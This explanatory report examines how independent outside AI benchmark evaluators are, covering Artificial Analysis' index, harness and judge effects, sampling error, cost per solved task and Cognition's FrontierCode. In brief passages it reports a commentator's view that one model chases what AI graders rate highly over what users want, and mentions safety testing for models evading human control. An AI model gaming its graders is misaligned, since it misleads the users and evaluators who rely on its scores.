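# How independent are the outside evaluators whose benchmarks guide partnerships with AI labs?

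## Who scores AI models before release, and what the scores are used for

Most companies that sell AI products are application developers. They rent models from labs, the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes. They then build products with these models, such as coding assistants or tools for drafting contracts. Each developer has to pick a lab to buy from, and the question comes up again with every new model.

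A buyer's staff can choose a model by trying the candidates on their own work and going by impression (hands-on testing, or a "vibe check"), or they can compare scores. Labs publish scores for their own models, and third-party evaluators publish scores for models they did not make. Many evaluators have dealings with the labs. Some sell them testing services, most need a lab's permission to get early access to a model, and a few buy the models they grade. A buyer therefore has to decide whether standard scores make the choice more objective than hands-on testing would, and whether a scorer with ties to the labs deserves trust.

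### One model's path to market

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it gave some outside companies pre-release access, which labs grant as they see fit. The testers included Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin (a program that uses a model to carry out programming jobs with little supervision), and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Both companies supplied praise for OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Harvey's head of applied research wrote that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". Staff of two organisations that score models, the ARC Prize Foundation and Epoch AI, also supplied praise.

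The announcement also included long tables of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that testers use to compare models. OpenAI had measured most of its own models' results itself. A result that a lab both measures and publishes is called a self-reported score. These scores can be accurate. For example, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, found that labs' own figures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, matched those from independent runs.

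One line in the tables in OpenAI's announcement of Astra came from an outside evaluator. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks several hundred models, combines a number of tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. The announcement opened by calling Astra the world's most intelligent model, but further down the page it listed index scores of 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

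On launch day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the same score, rounded to 61, and added the cost. Labs charge for each token, or word fragment, that a model reads or writes. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra as it currently does for Sol. Astra used fewer tokens, but a task on the index still cost about 75% more than it had with Sol. But on a separate index for coding agents, Astra equalled Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost.

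Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and added Astra to it on the same day. Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026) bases its case for the model mainly on FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition wrote and does not publish. FrontierCode grades a model's code on quality and on whether it is fit to merge into a real project. Astra scored within 0.4 points of the leader, Claude Fable 5, and was 64% cheaper. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been encouraging buyers to consider price in a similar way. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, he told VentureBeat that customers actually want "the price per task".

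The score may not have determined Cognition's decision to integrate the model. The integration was ready on the day the model came out, so Cognition had presumably decided before its customers saw any scores. Its engineers had also been using the model, and the post praises the clarity of Astra's test reports and videos alongside the figures.

### Why one model can have two scores

To take a long test, a model needs software that gives it tasks and tools, records what it has done and sets limits. This software is called the harness, or scaffold, and changing it can affect a score more than changing the model.

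Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme case of how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9%, for about $19,000, with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense long sessions.

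OpenAI printed the 99.9% in its tables beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol had earned its 7.8% with the standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the pairing without a warning. With the standard harness for both models, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain. ARC Prize defends both measurements. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the lab's version shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Developers who plan to use those features have good reason to want the higher figure, provided every rival gets the same treatment.

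ARC-AGI-3 is unusual only in the size of the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Epoch AI reported that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Instructions matter too. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, Astra ran on FrontierCode with a message asking for "clean, mergeable code" and no unnecessary test files. OpenAI based the message on one from its own coding product and said it had not tuned the wording for the test. But FrontierCode grades whether code is fit to merge, so the message described roughly what the graders would look for.

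Evaluators can grade a multiple-choice test with an answer key and a coding test by running the code, but for essays and slide decks many use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can have a sizable effect on the score. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added to its index a test of office work in which a judge compares two models' responses to the same prompt. The judge was Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The index also included Google's models.

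### The kinds of evaluator

Artificial Analysis runs many models through many tests and posts the results publicly. It says it aims to help developers and businesses choose the AI technology that suits them. It keeps pace with new releases, and in the first three days of September 2026 it published analyses of new models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Vals AI does similar work with an emphasis on professional fields such as law and finance.

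The labs pay attention to their scores. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* called the Intelligence Index "the independent scorecard both companies cite", referring to Anthropic and Google. Artificial Analysis now ranks models by cost as well. In November 2026, its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* listed that model first for intelligence, with 65 points, and last of 73 models for cost, at $26.54 per task.

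Scores on the index change when its makeup changes. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or revised most of the component tests and weighted knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at a quarter each. Astra's score fell from 61 in September to 57 on the new version. Sixty per cent of the new index rests on private test sets or hidden answers. Such held-out material is meant to stop labs from training their models on the test.

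Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, rates models by people's preferences and has no answer key. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response before learning their names. Arena uses a statistical method called Bradley-Terry to calculate each model's rating from the votes. The gap between two ratings gives the probability that a voter will prefer one model to the other. Labs also enter unreleased models under codenames. Arena's *FAQ* presents this as a chance for the public to shape models still in development. For the lab it is private testing, in which a lab runs an unreleased model through an evaluator's test and gets the result before anyone else, or is the only one to get it.

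Epoch AI belongs to a smaller group of evaluators, the research nonprofits, which study AI progress and publish scores as part of that work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published by Epoch, put Astra first on the organisation's own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. The Artificial Analysis index had Astra about five points behind Fable 5.1. For software engineering alone, Epoch also had Fable 5.1 ahead, by 167 to 164. Both organisations measured carefully, but they picked different tests and combined them differently, so a buyer who read only one index would have favoured a different model depending on which it was.

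Application developers such as Cognition and Harvey test models because their products depend on them. Their tests come closest to real work in one trade, and labs want to hear about the failures before launch. These private tests can also become public benchmarks. A customer of the labs wrote FrontierCode, which now makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, the best-known outside evaluation.

Safety evaluators test whether a model is dangerous, such as by helping an attacker or evading human control. METR, a nonprofit, is a leading example, and governments have set up their own evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, METR, the institute and a third body, Frontier Design, tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. Labs usually publish evaluators' findings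 in their own safety documents. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on outside evaluations by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, another safety group. Application developers seldom choose a supplier based on these findings, but labs use them to persuade governments and large customers that a model is fit to release.

### What "partnership" covers

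Companies in this market use the word "partnership" loosely. In the simplest case, a developer makes one lab's model the default in its product. The developer may also commit to a large amount of usage in exchange for a discount or guaranteed capacity. Some partnerships give the developer early access to a model, often in return for only its engineers' time and feedback. Others involve joint marketing, where the lab's announcement includes praise from the developer and the developer's announcement features the lab's new model. A lab may also pay an outside evaluator to test a model, which makes the evaluator a supplier to the lab.

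One relationship can combine several of these. Cognition tested Astra early, praised it in OpenAI's announcement and offered it to its own customers the same day. In the cloud version of Devin, Cognition added Astra to a mixture of models. Cognition's post gives no commercial terms.

### How an evaluator can come to depend on a lab

The most obvious way to influence evaluators is through money. Arena supports itself by offering evaluations to businesses, developers and "model labs", and Artificial Analysis sells custom benchmarking. A lab that dislikes its results can take its business elsewhere. Help in kind can also matter because testing is expensive. A single ARC-AGI-3 run, for example, cost $26,000. When Epoch AI compared companies that host models, OpenRouter, which resells access to models, paid for the usage on its own platform. Epoch disclosed this and stated that it had kept full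 editorial control.

Early access to a model, which only the lab can grant, can matter more than money to an evaluator whose readers want a verdict on launch day. An article from the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index*, reproduces a post in which Artificial Analysis wrote that it had "supported" Anthropic with pre-release evaluation. The same post reported that the model cost 20% more per task than its predecessor, so early access did not stop the company from publishing an unfavorable result. It is harder to tell whether early access softens other judgements, because evaluators that lose it or never get it have no launch-day scores to compare.

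A lab may also influence which scores the public sees. Arena adds a codenamed model's score to its public leaderboard only if the model meets both the lab's release criteria and Arena's policy. A lab can therefore enter several versions of a model, and those it decides not to release never appear on the leaderboard.

Ownership ties arise when an evaluator shares an investor with a company whose products it scores, or with a publication that reports its scores. Artificial Analysis names its backers, who include the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Ng also founded DeepLearning.AI, whose article on the Artificial Analysis index disclosed his investment.

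Competition is the source of bias that buyers most easily overlook, because it can push a lab's score down as well as up. Cognition needs OpenAI's models, and wants them early and at a good price. But OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cognition's Devin. Cognition gains if customers believe that a product using several labs' models is better than one tied to a single lab, and it owns a benchmark that ranks the labs.

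## What a capability and cost score can settle, worked through with numbers

Cognition's FrontierCode is one of nine tests behind the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis publishes its method for the index, including the weights, the software that runs each test and the models that grade the answers, so a buyer can work out what the final number depends on. The details below come from its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1, which took effect in November 2026.

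### Nine tests, one number

| Test | What the model does | Written by | Weight | Tasks × attempts | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | Artificial Analysis | 15% | 91 × 1 | Panel of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models |
| AutomationBench | Workflows across simulated business apps | Zapier | 5% | 657 × 1 | Program |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | Surge AI | 5% | 100 × 5 | OpenAI model |
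| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | Cognition | 15% | 132 × 3 | Program and OpenAI model |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | Stanford researchers, Laude Institute, volunteers | 10% | 66 × 3 | Program |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows on the command line | Stanford researchers and the Terminal-Bench team | 15% | 70 × 3 | Program |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | CritPt team | 10% | 40 × 5 | Program |
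| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | Artificial Analysis | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | OpenAI model |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | OpenAI model |

Artificial Analysis calculates the index as a weighted average of a model's test scores, each from 0 to 100. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so a model that gains ten points on that test gains 1.5 points on the index.

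Nobody set the weight of each task directly; it follows from the benchmark's share of the index and its number of tasks. CritPt has 40 problems and makes up 10% of the index, so each problem is worth a quarter of a point. AutomationBench has 657 tasks and makes up 5%, so one CritPt physics problem moves the index as much as about 33 AutomationBench office workflows.

Putting such different results on one scale takes more decisions. In AA-Briefcase, judges check submissions against a list and compare them in pairs, and a formula turns the verdicts into an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. To get a score out of 100, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 20. When version 5 launched in October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led this test with a rating of 1,812, which converts to 65.6 and adds 9.8 points to the model's index score. If the company divided by 15 instead,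 every gap between two models on this test would count for a third more.

GDP.pdf has 1,275 grading criteria for its 100 tasks, about 13 each, and an attempt earns credit only if it meets all the criteria for its task. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time, and missed them independently, it would produce a flawless answer about 51% of the time. Artificial Analysis also reports the average share of criteria met, on which the same model would score 95%. The index uses the stricter figure, which suits a buyer who needs finished work. A buyer whose staff will check and correct every draft might learn more from the average.

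### Who writes the questions

Zapier, which sells software that connects business apps, and Cognition are both customers of the labs. Their two benchmarks make up a fifth of the index. Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, so its own tests make up 30% of it.

Artificial Analysis, not Cognition, grades the FrontierCode entries on the index, running the tasks in its own harness with an LLM judge it picked. But Cognition, working with maintainers of open-source projects, chose the 132 tasks and wrote the grading criteria. The choice of tasks can easily favour a model, deliberately or not, and outsiders would struggle to notice. *AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' catalogue of its tests, lists FrontierCode, AutomationBench and the company's own two tests as private. Keeping the questions private guards against training on them, but it also prevents buyers from checking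 whether the questions resemble their own work, except through the samples that Artificial Analysis publishes for its own two tests.

Until October 2026, the Artificial Analysis index included a test based on GDPval, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations written by OpenAI, one of the labs it ranks. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its own version of GDPval 20% of the index, more than any other test. It cut the weight to 10% in September and dropped the test in version 5. OpenAI got no obvious benefit. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the test with a rating of 1,818, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,531. OpenAI may still have had a smaller advantage, since GPT-5.5 might have done worse on office tasks written by someone else.

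The choice of tests can change the results a great deal even when nobody has a motive to skew them. The best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, trailed the leader by 3 points on the September version of the index and by 12 on version 5. When the tests changed, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 63 points in August to 51 in September, a larger drop than Astra's. The index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, so a buyer comparing a new model with last spring's needs scores for both from the same version.

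### Who marks the answers

Programs alone grade 40% of the index. They run the model's code, inspect the simulated apps afterwards or compare a physics answer with the solution. For another 45%, the only LLM judge is an OpenAI model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna. AA-Briefcase, the remaining 15%, has a panel of LLM judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the labs the index ranks.

How much this matters depends on what the judge has to decide. On HLE-Diamond it compares a model's final answer with the official one, which leaves little room for favouritism, and Artificial Analysis chose that judge after checking its verdicts against people's. The AA-Briefcase judges decide which of two submissions has deeper analysis or looks more professional. These are matters of taste, and a judge might well favour the style of related models.

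Artificial Analysis uses the panel to reduce that kind of bias. It assigns each comparison to one judge and divides the comparisons evenly among the three judges. Suppose, hypothetically, that every judge scores its own lab's models six points too high. With a single judge, that judge's lab would gain six points on the test and 0.9 on the index. With the panel, each of the three labs would gain two points on the test and 0.3 on the index, because its own judge scores only a third of the comparisons. These gains cancel out among the three labs, but a model from Meta or DeepSeek, which have no judge on the panel, would still lose 0.3 index points relative to each of them.

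The company's own records contain some evidence about the size of these effects. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna replaced the models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google that had each graded one of three question-and-answer tests. Artificial Analysis reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings after the switch. That is reassuring for tests with an answer key, but it comes from the evaluator itself and provides little evidence about AA-Briefcase.

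Judges can also be inconsistent without favouring anyone. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria on one test in its separate index for coding agents to get more consistent verdicts. It now asks the judge five times about each criterion.

Models may also learn what graders like. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, buyers will find the model less useful than its scores on LLM-graded tests suggest.

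### The software and settings around the model

Tests in which the model uses tools, either to write and run code or to operate apps, make up 70% of the index, and the harness matters most on these tests. Epoch AI, which measured the differences of up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, also tried several prompts and settings on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that can easily be due to chance with so few questions.

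Artificial Analysis gives every model the same harness on a given test. For both Terminal-Bench tests it uses mini-swe-agent, which never summarises earlier work, so the model always sees the full record. On the science version, commands that run longer than 30 seconds must go into the background. As with ARC Prize's standard harness, using the same harness for every model can hold back one that does better when it condenses long sessions.

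The connection to the lab's servers can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its own newer interface, and the Chinese lab MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service test. Both labs have a stake in getting evaluators to use their interfaces. Epoch's own tests covered open-weight models, which many companies host, and found that hosts handled a recent model noticeably worse than an established one, with errors and cut-off answers. An evaluator that publishes on launch day therefore risks a score that reflects the host's early problems as well as the model's ability.

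A buyer also has to choose an effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 of the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, where it cost about ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is much larger than the one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the runner-up, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57 at maximum effort. Mowshowitz noted a similar case in late November, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals at 62 one step down.

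Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index is a better guide for companies that intend to buy a finished coding agent. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode's 132 tasks inside complete agents and lists each combination of agent, model and settings in its own row.

### How much of a lead can be luck

A benchmark tests a model on a sample of possible tasks. FrontierCode could have used 132 other tasks, and a model would have done somewhat better or worse on those. The standard error measures how much a score typically differs from the model's true success rate because of which tasks were chosen. When each task is scored pass or fail, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks.

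A hypothetical model that solves 60% of 132 tasks in a single run has a standard error of 4.3 points, because the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 132 is 0.043. If a second model scores about the same and the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 times the square root of two, or about 6 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of about 12 points or more between two equally capable models roughly 5% of the time.

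Repeated attempts reduce the standard error, but by less than the same number of new tasks would. Suppose the model solves each task in the easy half of a test 90% of the time and each task in the hard half 30% of the time, for a true average of 60%. Three attempts at each task average out some of the luck within it and cut the standard error from 4.3 to about 3.3 percentage points. Treating the 396 attempts as separate tasks would give 2.5, which is too optimistic because there are still only 132 tasks. Even unlimited attempts would leave an error of 2.6, which only more tasks can reduce.

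Comparing two models task by task measures the gap between them more precisely than comparing their overall scores. Both face the same tasks, so a test that happens to be hard is hard for both, and only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't affect the gap. Suppose model A solves 79 of the 132 tasks and model B solves 73, a gap of 4.5 points. Both solve 69 of the same tasks, A alone solves 10 and B alone solves 4. Accounting for this overlap reduces the standard error of the difference from 6 points to 2.8. A's lead could still be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, each of the 14 tasks that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 4, in either direction, would turn up about 18% of the time.

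Actual leads on the index are often this small. At the launch of version 5, Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 5.5 first on FrontierCode with 46%, and three other models tied at 42%. A four-point lead on 132 tasks is weak evidence that one model is better. Three attempts per task and a paired comparison would narrow the error, but a reader with only the two percentages can't make the paired comparison, because it requires results for each task.

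The same arithmetic gives a rough error for the whole index. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, because Elo ratings need a different method, and assumes that a model scores 60% on everything else, with the same split into easy and hard tasks. With the number of attempts that Artificial Analysis makes, the standard error is about 1.1 index points for one model and about 1.6 for the difference between two models, before any pairing. More than half of this uncertainty comes from the two science tests, which together have only 110 tasks but a quarter of the weight. Opus 5.5's lead over Astra, 58 to 57, is well inside the margin of error, while the 8-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon is well outside it.

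Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that competition was moving towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness.

### What a solved task costs

Artificial Analysis reports a cost per index task next to each score. For each test, it adds up the tokens the model read and wrote, prices them at pay-as-you-go rates and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages the nine results using the index weights. Labs charge less for text they have recently processed, so the company also allows for how often a model typically gets that discount. The reported cost of running the whole index excludes repeat runs of the same task.

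A model with a low price per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than the previous Sonnet. At normal prices it would cost more per task than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 2 to 3 points higher. Safety filters can also add to the cost. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, and the customer still pays for them.

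The Decoder put the price of a full index run with Fable 5 at $9,940. In early 2025, Artificial Analysis had spent $109 to run GPT-4o on seven benchmarks, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The tests differed, but the rise in cost helps explain why few outsiders repeat these measurements.

Models often differ far more in cost than in score. At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27, about an eighth as much. Whether Opus is worth the extra money depends on what happens when the model fails, which the index doesn't measure.

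In an invented example, Model A costs $2.00 per attempt and solves 60% of tasks, while Model B costs $1.20 and solves 50%. On 100 tasks, A costs $200 and solves 60, or $3.33 per solved task. B costs $120 and solves 50, or $2.40 per solved task, so B looks like the better buy.

But somebody has to find and clean up after each failure. If that takes $5 of staff time per failure, A's 40 failures add $200 and B's 50 add $250, which brings the cost per solved task to $6.67 for A and $7.40 for B.

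| Cost per solved task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures cost nothing | $3.33 | $2.40 |
| Each failure costs $2.80 | $5.20 | $5.20 |
| Each failure costs $5.00 | $6.67 | $7.40 |

The ranking flips when a failure costs $2.80. A company that drafts marketing copy and throws the bad drafts away probably loses less than that per failure, while a bank that has to trace an error through its accounts loses far more.

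The answer also depends on what the company does with the failed tasks. The calculations above divide the bill by the number of solved tasks and leave the failures unsolved. If an employee instead finishes every failed task by hand, again for $5 each, all 100 tasks get done with either model. The total is then $400 with A and $370 with B, so B is cheaper again. A would be cheaper only if finishing a failed task cost more than $8.

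Luck also affects the measured success rates. If they came from a 132-task test, each has a standard error of a little over 4 points. Suppose A's true rate is 56% and B's is 54%, so each measured score is off by only 4 points. At $5 per failure, A then costs $7.50 per solved task and B costs $6.48, which reverses the middle part of the argument above. A buyer should repeat the calculation with slightly different success rates before signing anything. If the winner changes, the test hasn't settled which one to buy.

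The index can't serve as the success rate in this calculation because it mixes pass rates with Elo ratings and a measure of how often models make things up. FrontierCode's percentages aren't success rates either. According to Artificial Analysis, an attempt scores zero if it fails an essential check and between 70% and 100% otherwise. A score of 46% could therefore mean that anywhere from 46% to about 66% of attempts passed.

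### The same test for everyone

A standard index involves arbitrary choices, but it removes two problems that spoil most comparisons between labs' own claims. Every model gets the same prompts, tools and limits on a given test, with small exceptions, such as a sampling setting that labs may recommend for their own models. Every model also takes all nine tests, so a lab can't leave out its bad results. Labs can still choose which results to advertise, but a buyer can look up the rest. Mowshowitz remarked that OpenAI selected its launch charts for GPT-6.2, several of which used the Artificial Analysis index or its component tests, to make its models look cheap for their ability.

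Hands-on testing usually has neither safeguard. An engineer who tries one model on Monday and another on Thursday will phrase requests differently and remember the failures that annoyed them most.

Testing every model under the same conditions doesn't correct mistakes in the test. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave programs on one of its science tests 60 seconds to run, so it marked some correct but slow code as wrong. Around the same time, it corrected 16 answer keys on a 100-question test about long documents. Such errors can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. For example, a time limit that is too short hurts whichever model writes the slowest correct code.

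The buyer's work may also look nothing like the test. The index is mostly text and mostly English. To keep the comparison fair on GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts the text from each document itself and ignores the labs' document features, which a company that processes contracts would probably use. The index average also hides what each model is good at. At the launch of version 5, Opus 5.5 was four points ahead of Astra on FrontierCode and four points behind it on Terminal-Bench-Science. Six models led at least one of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, even though it was 12 points behind the leader on the index. With only 66 tasks in that test, some of Kimi's lead may be luck. A company that mostly needs command-line work done should still try Kimi on its own jobs, which the index alone would not suggest.

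## What application developers report about testing unreleased models

To learn whether Kimi or any other model suits its work, a company has to try it on that work. Some labs invite application developers to do this before a model is public, and several developers have described their experience. Each account is one company's description of its own testing, usually in a post that also advertises something, so these accounts show what can happen but not how often.

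### Cognition's private tests

*A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (Cognition, 2024) reports that OpenAI offered Cognition access to the o1 models before release and the chance to give feedback. Cognition spent several weeks running the models in place of GPT-4o in a simplified version of Devin, its coding agent, and scored the results on a private benchmark called cognition-golden. The tasks imitated customers' requests, including typos, and some came with a simulated user who could answer Devin's questions. AI agents did part of the grading, for instance by logging into a dashboard that Devin had built and checking its charts.

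Scores went up with o1. Cognition also reported that the models were several times slower than OpenAI's earlier ones and less consistent at following detailed instructions. It ended the post by saying it was excited to "partner with OpenAI on this release".

In October 2025 Russell Kaplan, Cognition's president, told The Information that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all asked Cognition to run unreleased models on its main benchmark, Junior Dev. The benchmark contains problems that a junior developer might face, in several programming languages. It focuses mainly on changing existing code, which takes up more of a programmer's day than writing new programs. Cognition also measures how long an agent takes to solve each problem.

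Cognition gives the labs a score and tells them where a model is weak, for example if it struggles with questions that depend on a very long text. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on Junior Dev, followed by OpenAI's models, though Kaplan said the gaps between labs had been narrowing.

Kaplan said Cognition kept a private test because it had found that tuning Devin to do well on SWE-bench alone didn't make it better at real tasks. A private test also keeps its answers out of training data.

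The feedback makes the scores harder to interpret, though. A lab that fixes the faults Cognition complains about should do better on Cognition's test next time. Cognition's customers benefit if the test resembles their work, but the higher score is weaker evidence about coding in general, because the lab has had private feedback from the company that runs the test.

### How Cognition built FrontierCode

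Cognition published a more ambitious benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks drawn from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes get into a project, wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task. The 100 hardest tasks form the Main subset, and the 50 hardest form Diamond.

Each task has its own list of criteria. Ordinary programs check some of them, such as whether the new code solves the problem and whether it breaks anything else. One check runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. An LLM judge grades more subjective qualities such as readability. Another LLM adjusts the official tests when a correct solution uses different function names. The maintainer marks essential criteria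 as blockers, and an attempt that fails any blocker scores zero.

The published example shows how much the grading depends on the maintainer's taste. The task asked for a single function to print every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. Users would see the same text either way, but the output could become inconsistent if somebody later changed the function, so the maintainer had made this a blocker. Whether a company would agree with that grade probably depends on whether it needs to maintain the code for years or just produce a quick demo.

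Cognition also tested its own grading for flaws. Each task's author tried to pass with bad code, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to check that it passed. Devin also looked for loopholes. The author then had to write four solutions of differing quality, spread across the scale from 0 to 100%. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

Lu and colleagues say that all this gives FrontierCode an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test in the SWE-bench family. A false positive is a wrong solution that a test accepts. As a made-up example, if SWE-Bench Pro accepted 20 of every 100 wrong solutions, FrontierCode would accept about four. Later in the same post, however, the 81% covers misclassifications of both kinds, including good solutions that a test rejects, and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks". It would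 be odd for these two different measures to give the same number. Cognition made the comparison itself, and outsiders can't repeat it without the private tasks. An improvement is easy to believe given the care that went into each task, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on Diamond, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% while using as little as a quarter of the tokens. Rivals caught up quickly on the easier subsets, and in October Cognition replaced the test. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers and a new emphasis on thoroughness. For instance, if a bug is in two places and the request mentions only one, a thorough agent fixes both.

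The newest figures are from late November. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports 47.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, 43.8% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 41.3% for SWE-2.1 and 28.9% for Grok 4.7. Four weeks earlier, Cognition had published 45.5% for Opus 5.5 on the same test, so a lead of a point or two means very little.

### A customer that grades its suppliers and competes with them

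Cognition buys models from labs, scores them, advises the labs on how to improve them, and trains competing coding models of its own, including SWE-2.1. In the summer of 2026, it used the FrontierCode benchmark both to rate labs' models for customers and to promote its own. On 12 August, Cognition's *Grok 4.6 is now available in Devin* (2026) told customers that xAI's new model trailed only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on FrontierCode. On 3 September, Cognition used the benchmark to recommend GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used it to show that SWE-2 beat Grok 4.6 on score and cost and came within a few points of Astra at a quarter of the price.

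A company in Cognition's position is arguably a better judge than a neutral outsider, because it loses money if it picks badly. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026) put Cognition's annualised revenue at $492 million in May, from customers such as Goldman Sachs and Mercedes-Benz, who would notice if Devin got worse. Cognition works with several labs, so it has no obvious reason to prefer one of them. It also sees how models fail in real projects, which an evaluator running standard tests does not. The labs keep coming back to it, though perhaps for the publicity as well as the advice.

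Some of Cognition's conduct supports the argument. Its own model, SWE-2, scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, third of the eight models Cognition compared, but fell to 23.9% and sixth place on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 lost only nine points. A company that wrote its benchmark mainly to sell its own model would probably not have published those results. Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks, and its scores for Opus 5.5 and Astra, the two leaders at the time, were within a point of Cognition's.

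Most sites that repeat the scores provide no such check. Epoch AI says that the figures in its *FrontierCode 1.1* come from Cognition's own leaderboard. It also notes that the models ran in different harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin, and that Cognition gave zero to runs it judged to have looked up solutions online. Both choices are reasonable, but Cognition is making them about its competitors' models.

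The counterargument is that Cognition is ranking itself. When it launched SWE-2, the headline was that the model came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode while costing 64% less. The same post included results from Terminal-Bench 4, a test Cognition didn't write, but the headline left them out. SWE-2 scored 27.3% on that test and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. SWE-2 did beat Fable 5.1 on two other outside tests, so FrontierCode was not its only favorable result.

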